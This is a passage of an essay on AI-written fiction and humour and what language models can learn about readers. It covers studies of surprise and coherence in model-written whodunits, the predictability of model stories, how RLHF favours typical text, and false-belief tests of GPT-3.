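A reader can't both miss and understand a clue at the same moment, but can miss it at first and understand it later. Before the revelation, a reader of *Ackroyd* may give Sheppard a 0.05 probability of being the murderer. After Poirot names him, the reader thinks back to the chair and the evasions and sees that they justified a probability closer to 0.9. Wagner and colleagues call this improvement the hindsight gap. If the solution fully explains the clues, the hindsight gap can replace the intelligence gap in the bound, so a story that is both surprising and coherent needs a large hindsight gap.

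Detective writers have long called this combination fair play. A story has it if the reader has a real chance of solving the mystery but the solution is still hard to find. The theorem also implies that fair play gets harder as a story gets longer, because each useful clue means the writer needs more misdirection.

The doctor joke works in a similar way, since its last line changes what the whispering meant. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) finds the same pattern in fiction generally, where she thinks events should surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards.

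An ending can seem inevitable without being fair play. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A reader may therefore feel that an ending was solvable when the clues never supported it. Wagner and colleagues call this "faux fair play". Insight carries a similar risk, because a reader who finds a change of mind justified afterwards may be mistaken.

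### What happened when models wrote whodunits

Wagner and colleagues had 13 language models each write roughly ten detective stories of 25 paragraphs. They told the models to include a culprit, an innocent character who looks guilty, and clues that would make sense once the culprit was known.

The researchers then simulated two of the idealised readers. For the gullible reader, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to name the likeliest culprit after each paragraph as if the events were real, ignoring any tricks by the author. For the know-it-all reader, they had the model that wrote each story continue it up to 20 times from each of several points, and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty. They scored surprise as the share of the story during which the gullible reader was wrong, and coherence as the share during which the know-it-all was right. A story's fair-play score is the know-it-all's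 accuracy minus the gullible reader's.

| Model | Surprise | Coherence | Fair play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.491 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.798 | 0.687 | 0.485 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.646 | 0.584 | 0.230 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.352 | 0.734 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.562 | 0.480 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.574 | 0.466 | 0.040 |

Surprise and coherence were not significantly correlated across 100 stories (correlation −0.095). If both reflected a model's general skill, stories with more of one would tend to have more of the other. Larger and newer models weren't consistently better. Llama 3.3 70B did far worse than the older Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

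The researchers also measured coherence by how often people picked the right culprit, and this measure had a correlation of −0.383 with surprise across 36 stories. This is weaker evidence for a conflict between coherence and surprise than it looks, because the surprise score is based on how often the simulated gullible reader is wrong. The correlation will therefore be negative whenever people and the simulated reader are misled by the same false clues.

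With about ten stories per model, the ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated. GPT-4o and the Gemini 1.5 models also date from 2024. The set-up may have held back the models that reason before they write, because the researchers discarded the models' reasoning, including any plan for the clues, after every paragraph.

Repetition is another problem for the coherence score. In the stories by Gemini 1.5 Pro, every victim was named Blackwood, as were nine in ten culprits. The know-it-all reader could do well by learning the model's habits, without using the clues. Surprise also depends on the reader, since someone on their tenth story by that model would immediately suspect a Blackwood, while a first-time reader might suspect anyone.

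### Christie, Conan Doyle and twenty readers

For published stories, the measures mostly agreed with critics. The gullible reader was wrong for 64% of the average Hercule Poirot story by Christie, but for only 34% of the average Sherlock Holmes story by Arthur Conan Doyle. People named the right culprit for 75% of the text in the Holmes stories and 66% in the Poirot stories. But they had only a small advantage over the gullible reader in the Holmes stories, so those scored 0.067 for fair play, compared with 0.325 for the Poirot stories.

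The comparison uses ten Poirot and nine Holmes stories, and people read only five of the Poirot stories and six of the Holmes stories. It also reflects a difference in genre. Many Holmes stories are about how someone committed a crime, and the researchers' list of suspects for "A Scandal in Bohemia" had to include Holmes and Watson. These famous stories may also have been in the training data of the model used as the gullible reader.

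In "The Man with the Twisted Lip", people did worse than the gullible reader. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people expected a twist and so dismissed the obvious suspect, in which case their knowledge of the genre misled them.

Twenty people read 54 of the generated stories and 11 published ones, rating each from 1 to 5 for coherence, fairness, enjoyment and surprise. The published stories averaged much higher on coherence (4.39 against 2.99), fairness (3.91 against 2.77) and enjoyment (4.21 against 2.65), but slightly lower on surprise (3.32 against 3.44). Enjoyment had a correlation of 0.71 with coherence and only 0.06 with surprise.

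These ratings don't fit the complaint that models write coherent but unsurprising text. The models surprised people about as much as Christie and Conan Doyle did, but their stories were less coherent. One reason may be that several of the models were small or old. The best-liked generated stories, by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored about 3.7 for coherence, and nobody rated stories by the newer Gemini 3 models. The prompt also required a misleading suspect and a revelation, so the models weren't surprising readers unprompted. And people can find an ending surprising because it makes no sense.

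Elkins suggests that models have trouble combining surprise with inevitability because they commit to each sentence before writing the next. They can plan ahead to some extent, and she cites Anthropic research in which a model writing a rhyming couplet picked candidate rhymes before it began the line. But that plan covered only a line or two, while a mystery writer may need to plant a clue many pages before it matters. Elkins also warns that a model's failures may partly reflect how people prompt it. Her group got noticeably different fiction from the same model when it changed its prompts and way of working.

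### Guessing the ending a hundred times

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, tested whether models keep readers guessing in ordinary short stories, where the prompt doesn't ask for a mystery. They wanted to measure narrative tension, which they take to depend on how hard the ending is to predict. Their measure, 100-Endings, works as follows:

1. At a point in the story, a language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the text so far and makes 100 separate predictions of how the story will end.
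2. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with the real remainder of the story and judges whether they match.
3. The share of predictions that don't match is the "no-rate". If 85 of the 100 are wrong, the no-rate is 0.85.
4. The researchers repeat this after nearly every sentence, from 10% to 99% of the way through, and average the results.

They applied it to stories from *The New Yorker*, to two collections of amateur fiction, and to stories by the ten models that ranked highest on EQ-Bench Creative Writing. In that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, such as the quality of the prose.

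| Stories | Number | Average no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Top ten models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

The models' stories were the easiest to predict, even though the automated judge rated them above professional fiction. The difference in predictability was greatest near the end. When at least four-fifths of a story had been revealed, about 61% of predictions were still wrong for the *New Yorker* stories, compared with about 22% for the models' stories.

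Two romances illustrate the difference. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a husband walks a female guest home, and they look out of the window of her tiny flat. Nothing happens between them, though it might have. The no-rate is still 0.45 when the story is 91% complete. In a story by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a film star hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. Nearly two-thirds of the way through, the owner invites him to have tea in the back room. This makes their attraction plain, and the no-rate drops to 0.29 and stays low.

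The *New Yorker* stories were on average more than twice as long as the models' stories, which might have made their endings harder to predict. But when Sui and colleagues divided the stories into four groups by length, the *New Yorker* stories had the highest late no-rate in every group, and the models' stories had the lowest in most of them. Genre made little difference among the *New Yorker* stories. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure, the averages changed by only about 0.001.

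It is less clear whether the measure captures what human readers feel. Five experts in the humanities rated the tension of six stories, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the no-rate. With only six stories, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.156). Models wrote all six stories, so the study didn't test whether readers feel more tension in *New Yorker* fiction.

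The judge is another weak point. When two experts agreed on whether a prediction matched, the judge agreed with them 68% of the time. It was least reliable late in the story, where the experts agreed with each other most and where the main result lies. The article also describes the judge's task inconsistently. According to the main text, a vague similarity doesn't count as a match, but under the judge's instructions in the appendix, the right general direction or a matching emotional arc is enough. The experts used the strict standard, so their task was partly different from the judge's.

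Other models' stories may also be easy for Qwen to predict because it would have written something similar. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It compared 10,272 published stories with versions that five recent models wrote from the same premises. The models' choices of plot and structure resembled one another much more than they resembled the human authors' choices. Such stories might be less predictable to a reader unused to them than they are to Qwen.

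### Surprise without sense

A story can have a high no-rate and still be bad. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictability is necessary for tension but not sufficient, since a story can be unpredictable because it is incoherent. Their measure can't distinguish a well-prepared twist from an arbitrary ending, because it doesn't test whether the earlier text makes sense in hindsight.

Russell and colleagues come closer to measuring this. Human stories differed from the models' in, among other features, how far a revelation made readers reinterpret earlier scenes. The models' stories more often had tidy plots with a single storyline and explained their themes outright. A language model labelled the stories for these features, though its labels agreed well with people's on a sample. If the pattern is right, the models' stories lack gaps that readers notice only in hindsight, as well as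 uncertainty about the ending.

Adding surprise alone is easy. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), researchers forced models that had only been pretrained to change the subject at intervals, and a language-model judge rated the results as more surprising. The three human readers penalised the loss of fluency more than the judge did. They agreed only modestly with one another about how surprising or coherent each passage was, much like the people who rated puns.

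One model can still beat another on both coherence and surprise. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), which tries to steer stories by predicting readers' responses, GPT-5.5's unsteered stories scored higher than Qwen3.5-27B's for coherence (about 4.6 against 3.9) and, by a smaller margin, for surprise (about 2.4 against 2.1). Post-training may partly explain why models' stories are predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's stories more predictable but barely changes which stories the model prefers as a judge.

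Language models may be able to write less predictable stories if they plan them first. Sui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a detailed plan before each story, including what to reveal and what to withhold. Its late no-rate rose from 0.137 to 0.340, and its EQ-Bench score did not change significantly. Human readers may have seen less improvement than the judge did. In a small sample from the six rated stories, replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones made the planned stories look more predictable than the unplanned ones. The researchers treat this reversal as a reason for caution because it rests on so few stories.

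### From plots to jokes and essays

Some jokes fit the detective framework well, such as the line about the Frisbee, whose two meanings are like two suspects. But most jokes don't come with a list of possible punchlines the way a whodunit comes with a list of suspects, so nobody can calculate how uninformed a reader is. Ritchie raised the same problem in his objection to Suls's theory of jokes.

A large hindsight gap doesn't make a text funny, either. *Ackroyd* has one of the most famous hindsight gaps in fiction, but few readers find it funny. Among puns, the surprise measure that He and colleagues devised was not reliably linked to funniness. A joke also has to be understood almost at once, while a mystery can take a chapter to explain its clues.

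Many essays state their main claim in the first paragraph and spend the rest defending it, so 100-Endings would probably rate them as having almost no tension. Elkins points out the same problem with romance novels. Readers know from the start that the couple will end up together, but they can't foresee how two people who dislike each other will get there. Ana, the reader in the birthday example, could likewise know from the first line that 23 people are probably enough for a shared birthday and still be surprised by the argument about pairs.

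Essays also have to fit the facts. Christie could decide that Sheppard was guilty and then arrange the clues to fit. A conspiracy theorist can do the same with real events, leading readers through puzzling details to a hidden culprit who seems to explain them all. Readers may experience a large hindsight gap and come away believing something false. The detective framework measures how well the clues support the solution, but not whether the solution is true.

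For the argument about audience models, the most important difference between the mystery and the essay is where the reader's mistake comes from. Wagner and colleagues describe writing for several kinds of reader at once as a test of theory of mind, and a mystery writer does have to foresee what readers will infer. But the writer supplies nearly all the evidence, and can mislead almost any reader by making Paton look guilty. Ana was mistaken about birthdays before she opened the essay, and an essayist who didn't know that would have had no reason to mention the pairs. A topical joke also relies on what its audience already thinks of a politician or a footballer. A model could therefore become very good at whodunits while knowing little about what particular readers believe.

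## What can training on text and ratings teach a model about readers?

A pretrained language model knows about readers only what helped it to predict text. Pretraining lowers a single number, the loss, which depends on how much probability the model gives to each token in the training text, given all the tokens before it. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

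Loss = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum is over all n tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A token adds 1 bit to the loss if p was 1/2, and about 10 bits if p was 1/1000.

Authors write for readers, so a network may have to learn something about readers to predict what authors write, even though the formula doesn't refer to readers.

### Predicting an author who has readers in mind

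A model that could tell from earlier pages which readers a writer had in mind would predict the next sentence better. After saying to fold in the egg whites, for example, a cookery writer would probably explain what folding is in a book for beginners, but move on to the oven in a book for chefs.

Andreas (2022) makes a more general version of this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. On his account, a writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something to somebody, and that intention produces the text. A network receives only the text, but it can predict the rest of a document better if it infers the beliefs and goals behind the part it has already processed.

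Andreas tested this on an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time.

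Something similar happened with real text in 2017, when Alec Radford and two colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted whether a rating was high or low with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit's value.

These experiments are about what an author believes or feels, while the argument about writing depends on a model of what the author thinks the reader knows. Andreas's reasoning should extend to this, because an author's beliefs include beliefs about the reader. But none of the experiments he surveys tested for it, and he warns that they found only narrow sets of beliefs that were useful for specific tasks.

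In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but to predict the primes from the product, a model must factorise it. Similarly, people can make up nonsense words without effort, but a model has to work out which ones a particular person will choose. On this view, to predict a comedian's new punchline, which may have taken a week to write, a network would need at least the comedian's knowledge of the crowd.

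Some commenters on the post accepted that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but objected to Yudkowsky's claim that it is harder than being a human. A task can reward improvement without limit even if no model gets far with it. Predicting comedians perfectly would require a very good model of audiences, but real networks predict imperfectly, and most of their improvement may come from learning other things.

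### The missing reactions

Most texts don't record whether anybody laughed. The best-known argument that text alone leaves out something essential is a thought experiment in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies to one islander in place of the other. The octopus manages small talk, but when the islander is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

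"Climbing towards NLU" describes an octopus that listens to two islanders' messages through an underwater cable but never sees the things they write about, such as bears. The octopus is better placed to learn about audiences than about bears, because when one islander tells a joke, the other's reply passes through the same cable. After years of listening, it could know which jokes got a "ha ha" and which got a change of subject. Training text also contains comments, reviews and transcripts that mark laughter in brackets. To predict those marks, a network has to predict when an audience will laugh.

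These records contain limited information about readers, though. A review of a novel is usually on a different page from the novel and judges the whole book, so it rarely shows which sentences worked. Comments come from people who chose to write them, and bored readers usually don't. A mark for laughter shows that a crowd laughed but not what they believed beforehand. A network could learn a lot from such records about what people generally find funny, but much less about why a line delighted one reader and meant nothing to another.

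### Good jokes and common jokes

The loss also does not reward choosing the funnier line. Suppose a set-up appears ten times in the training text, nine times with a feeble pun and once with an excellent punchline. The loss is lowest, at an average of 0.47 bits per joke, if the model gives the pun a probability of 0.9. If the model instead gave the excellent punchline a probability of 0.9, the average loss would be 3.0 bits. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to tell bad jokes as often as people do.

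A model could predict text better by working out whether the writer is a hack or a good comedian, which requires some grasp of the difference. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, observed that much of a language model's task is to work out which mistakes the current writer would make and then make them. A pretrained model's output can therefore understate what it is able to do.

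Andreas describes an experiment on truthfulness in which researchers asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Perhaps the right prompt could similarly get a model to write like a good comedian, although the true answers were often somewhere in the training text, whereas a new joke for a particular audience has to be invented.

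### Ten bits in twelve hundred

On a hypothetical 400-token comedy routine, a model's loss might average 3 bits per token, or 1,200 bits in total. If the decisive words in the punchline account for 10 of those bits, they make up less than 1% of the loss. A better understanding of the audience might reduce those 10 bits to 4. The same 6-bit reduction could come from predicting every token 0.015 bits better, through slightly better knowledge of spelling, grammar or facts. A model's loss could therefore fall steadily while its comic judgement barely changed.

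nostalgebraist had a similar doubt about larger models in general. The post agrees with enthusiasts that bigger networks would keep lowering the loss, and that a perfect predictor would need a large share of all human abilities. But the abilities people care about might lie in the very last sliver of loss, where differences would be too small to measure. To nostalgebraist, larger models seemed to go longer without blundering but to blunder just as badly when they did. In one sample, GPT-3 summarised a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and is later found in a hospital wing, then broke off into a cheerful review of the film.

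The post also wrongly predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning. By November 2021, its author had added a note conceding that some abilities appear quite suddenly as models grow. In August 2026, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, wrote in Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook* that models had gone from okay to superhuman at coding and mathematics. He gives much of the credit to reinforcement learning on problems that, unlike jokes, have checkable answers. The advance is therefore weak evidence of what larger-scale pretraining can do on its own.

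A better reply to the arithmetic is that an author's picture of the audience affects much more than the punchline. It helps determine which terms need explaining, which references the author can make and how formal the prose is. A network that tracked the audience could therefore predict many tokens slightly better across millions of documents. The logarithmic loss also penalises very bad predictions heavily, and nostalgebraist took this to mean that training improves a model's weakest areas first. Poorly predicted punchlines would then influence training more than their small share of the text suggests.

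nostalgebraist's post also quotes the essayist Gwern, who argued for scale on the basis of results. GPT-3 had gained a great deal of knowledge and flexibility over GPT-2 as its loss fell, so Gwern asked what a further fall of about 30% would bring. The total loss can't answer that for humour, because it doesn't show which tokens a model has become better at predicting. To find out whether larger models learn more about readers, researchers have to test for that knowledge directly.

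### Raters become the audience

Post-training brings people's reactions into the process. It usually starts with training on chosen examples, known as supervised fine-tuning. In the standard next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a preference model that gives each answer a score r, such that

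P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

They then train the writer to maximise

average score − β × D(new model ‖ old model)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance that Kao and colleagues also used for puns. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the model it started from. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), aims for the same result without a separate preference model.

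A preference model is an implicit audience model, since it predicts how people will react to a text that nobody has rated. A language model trained with one has therefore learned something from people's reactions, but the people who gave the ratings may differ from the people who will read its text.

Suppose 100 raters compare a joke about cricket with a joke about coffee. Thirty of them follow cricket, and each has a 90% chance of preferring the cricket joke. The other 70 each have a 10% chance. The cricket joke will win about 34% of the comparisons, so its score will be about 0.66 lower than the coffee joke's. If the old model was equally likely to tell either joke, and β is 0.1, the ideal result of training is a model that tells the coffee joke about 760 times as often as the cricket joke. It does this even for cricket fans, most of whom would prefer the cricket joke.

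The score can depend on the request, so a user who mentions cricket might still get the cricket joke. But that works only if the training data included similar requests and the raters judged the responses as a cricket fan would. A rater who knows nothing about cricket has to guess what a fan would find funny.

In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert argues that aiming for "the average user" suppresses the quirks that give prose a voice. Developers also have to balance style against helpfulness, clarity and other goals. He adds that developers often pay the people who produce training data by the item, which gives those people little reason to spend time on a rich or difficult answer. He offers no measurements, but the incentives he describes would favour text that is quick to approve.

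Rewards can also teach a model to ignore differences between users, even when its job is to find out how they differ. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to ask users about their preferences. The model asked eight users with different profiles the same three questions in the same order, though one was an artist who valued analogies and another was a researcher who valued citations. This example covers a single medical task, and the reward didn't come from human raters.

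Stories by post-trained models also tend to be alike. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) collected short stories that people and ten models wrote from the same 44 prompts. Annotators read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was by a person and the choice was between another person's story and a model's, they chose the model's 73% of the time. An average is likewise often closer to each member of a group than the members are to one another. The 73% figure comes from only 11 sets of stories, but automated comparisons of many more sets found the same tendency.

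### A taste for typical text

Averaging would matter less if raters' tastes differed at random. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that they lean in one direction, towards text that is more typical. The researchers modelled the score that a rater gives as

score = true quality + α × log(probability under a pretrained model) + noise

If α is above zero, raters reward an answer for being predictable as well as for being good. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another.

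Of two equally correct answers, the more typical one may have been better because it was easier to follow. The raters were also judging helpfulness, not humour. But a preference for typical answers is a poor guide for a writer who wants to surprise people.

*Verbalized Sampling* also shows mathematically how preference training magnifies a small bias. At the ideal end of training,

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

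When answers are equally good, training changes their relative probabilities only through the power γ. If three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 5, training changes them to about 92%, 7% and 1%. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preference data doesn't remove this effect, because even a perfectly accurate preference model would reproduce the raters' bias.

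But typicality can't easily explain every habit. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models write 20,000 stories in response to requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88% of the stories, and about half of the stories featured a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a collection of recent English novels. It was also rare in the pretraining data that the Allen Institute for AI published for its model OLMo 3.

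The 11 words were more common in the stories that OLMo 3 processed late in training. At least one appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference training and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning, a total of only 3,053 stories. A lighthouse might still be typical of what a pretrained model writes after a bare request for a story, which is an unusual way for a published story to begin. But this small set of examples may also have had a large effect, in which case the lighthouse stories reflect an accident of the training data more than any audience's taste.

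### Narrative Flattening

To find where in training the variety disappears, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model after each of four stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training by DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They gave each version the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of a human story and had it write five continuations, which they compared with the real one. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a public website for amateur fiction.

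The researchers measured how unevenly a story moves between topics by comparing the change in meaning from one sentence to the next. Human authors tend to stay with one subject for a while and then jump. They also used a classifier to label the emotion of each sentence, and a network that represents writing style to measure how much style varied between stories. The results for *The New Yorker* were roughly as follows.

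| Measure | Human authors | Pretrained only | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variety of style across stories (humans = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

The pretrained model didn't write like a human author either. Its continuations were full of conflict and varied wildly in style. Post-training overshot the human level on every measure except topic shifts, which were already more even than a human author's.

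Most of the loss of stylistic variety came before training on raters' preferences. Variety fell from 6.03 to 0.84 with supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.49 with preference training, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. Part of the first drop may come from a difference in prompts, because the pretrained model received only the story's opening, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. This difference doesn't affect the second drop. Topic shifts also became more even with both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and their unevenness ended 22% below the human level.

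The post-trained model moved further from *The New Yorker*'s fiction than from the amateur stories. Because *The New Yorker* edits its fiction, Li and colleagues reject the explanation that post-training simply does what a strict editor does, cutting melodrama and making the style consistent.

The share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by up to 17.8 percentage points between the three groups of human stories, but by only 3.3 points between the final model's continuations of them. The differences in style almost vanished too. The model was given at least 40% of each story, which is plenty of evidence about its intended readers, yet it continued a *New Yorker* story much as it continued an amateur one. A model trained for one average audience would do the same, but Li and colleagues could not identify the cause, and they didn't ask readers whether the continuations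 felt flat. Three other model families also produced less emotional writing after post-training, though the researchers compared only the start and end points of that training.

Other studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the stage depends on the data. They compared two lines of post-training from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks. The line that imitated the worked reasoning of two other models lost 62% of its variety in meaning during supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference training. The line with more varied examples lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training.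 So fine-tuning on the output of a few other models can make a model monotonous, even without training on ratings.

### Three explanations for dull prose

Some writers blame the dull prose of language models on the lack of any representation of the reader, others on post-training, and others on weak demand for better writing. These explanations imply different things about how pretrained models should behave.

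If the problem is that text prediction never teaches a model about readers, a pretrained model should be no funnier than a chatbot. Its writing would be more varied, but its good lines would suit the audience no better than chance. Bender and Koller's argument implies something like this. The Putanumonit blogger partly agrees. He thinks models cannot yet simulate a reader who is free to leave, but he also blames the raters.

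In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern says that RLHF makes chatbots boring, and that their prose therefore shows only the minimum that the underlying models can do. If so, a pretrained model should write much better than the chatbot made from it. As evidence, Gwern points to fiction that the original GPT-3 wrote in June 2020, which he thinks still reads well. He predicts that a strong, freely available pretrained model could suddenly transform high-end writing. Lambert partly agrees. In *How I Write*, on Interconnects, he says that a great writing model won't have gone through heavy RLHF, but elsewhere he calls pretrained models too unreliable to be great writers.

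The early successes depended heavily on the people who prompted the models and chose the samples. In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Gwern estimated that he read 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, and three to five of GPT-3's. The improvement is large, but the results still depended partly on Gwern's taste. In *The famous "bottomless pit" AI greentext is fake*, the programmer Sean Goedecke examines a GPT-3 joke that many people consider the funniest thing an AI has written. In the joke, the supervisor of a bottomless pit gets a new job supervising a regular pit and finds that it is bottomless too. The prompt already contained the opening, part of the middle and all of the ending except the last word. Goedecke concludes that models have never been funny, so post-training can't have made them less funny.

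He blames a lack of effort instead. AI companies haven't made humour a priority, he says, and could presumably train a model on the choices of people who laugh at the same jokes as you. Read and Lambert similarly point to the shortage of paying customers. Lambert's example is GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better prose than other models but was slow and expensive, so OpenAI soon withdrew it. This explanation could hold whether or not pretrained models are funny. If it is right, a serious attempt at better writing would succeed.

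Lambert has become less confident of that. In August 2026 he wrote that, besides being neglected by developers, writing is hard and lacks good training data. The same month, a reviewer at Every tested a new lab's model and found its prose less predictable but not necessarily better (*I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing*, 2026). That is one person's opinion of one model, and preference models built specifically for jokes test Goedecke's idea more directly.

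The few direct comparisons don't favour pretrained models. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiment, 16 stories from the pretrained model amounted to about 6.9 distinct kinds, compared with 2.6 after post-training. But a language-model judge preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time. A version that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and preference training kept nearly all the variety, but its stories won only about half the comparisons. Thennal and Hatzel left the pretrained version of a small model out of their study because it couldn't write a coherent story.

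These results count against the idea that a typical story from a pretrained model is better. They are weaker evidence against Gwern's claim, which is mainly about the best work of much larger models. The judge may also prefer typical text, as the raters do. And some variety seems to survive post-training, since Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of a pretrained model's variety just by asking its post-trained version for several answers with their probabilities.

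Another explanation has more to do with the audience than the model. A reader commenting on Interconnects argues that if the best human writer were cloned a billion times, everyone would soon tire of that writer's habits. A chatbot's style might bore someone who reads it every day, even if it might delight a new reader. Pretrained models would then have an advantage simply because they lack a single recognisable style.

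A fairer test would use a large pretrained model and its post-trained version. Researchers would ask both models to write jokes for several named groups, such as nurses and chess players, and have members of every group rate all the jokes, with none filtered out beforehand. If post-training is the reason the jokes are weak, raters should find the pretrained model's jokes funnier. If neither model has a usable picture of its audience, nurses should like the jokes meant for chess players about as much as the ones meant for nurses.

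## Can language models work out what other people believe?

Researchers mostly test what language models have learned about other people's beliefs with the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983 to study young children. In the usual version, the facts change while a character isn't looking, so a child who predicts the character's behaviour from the current facts gets it wrong.

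### Sean's book

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a written version of the task. In one story, Sean puts his book in a box and leaves to get a snack. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean then returns, wanting to read, and the model has to complete the sentence "Sean thinks the book is in the". The right answer is "box", although the book is now in the basket.

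A model might say "box" without taking any account of what Sean saw, perhaps because the box came first in the story. The researchers used several controls to rule this out:

- In a true-belief version, Sean watches Anna move the book before he leaves. The right answer is then "basket", so a model that always says "box" scores only 50%.
- Every story mentions each container twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last.
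- Half of the stories end with "Sean goes to get the book from the", which depends on the same belief but doesn't mention thinking.
- The researchers wrote all the stories themselves, so GPT-3 could not have met them in training.

Twelve scenarios in 16 versions each made 192 passages. To score GPT-3, the researchers compared the probabilities that it gave to the two containers:

Log-odds = log p(box) − log p(basket)

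A positive number counts as the answer "box" and a negative one as "basket". GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The human figure leaves out 543 of the 1,156 people recruited online, mostly because they wrongly answered questions about where the book really was. Adults can evidently fail this test just by reading carelessly. If the researchers had kept everyone who named one of the two containers, the human score would have been 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

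Beliefs about beliefs are harder to follow. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, used stories with up to seven levels, such as Megan knowing that Stephen knows what Elaine knows. The 117 students whose answers they kept did better than chance at every level. GPT-3 did about as well as the students up to four levels, but worse than them beyond that. It had almost no trouble with seven-level questions about other things, such as possession, so long chains alone don't explain its difficulty.

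### Kosinski, Ullman and the transparent bag

In February 2023, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski argued that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of training. Some of his tasks resembled the story about Sean. In others, a character found a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not succeed by memorising them. Kosinski initially reported that a November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 93% of the tasks.

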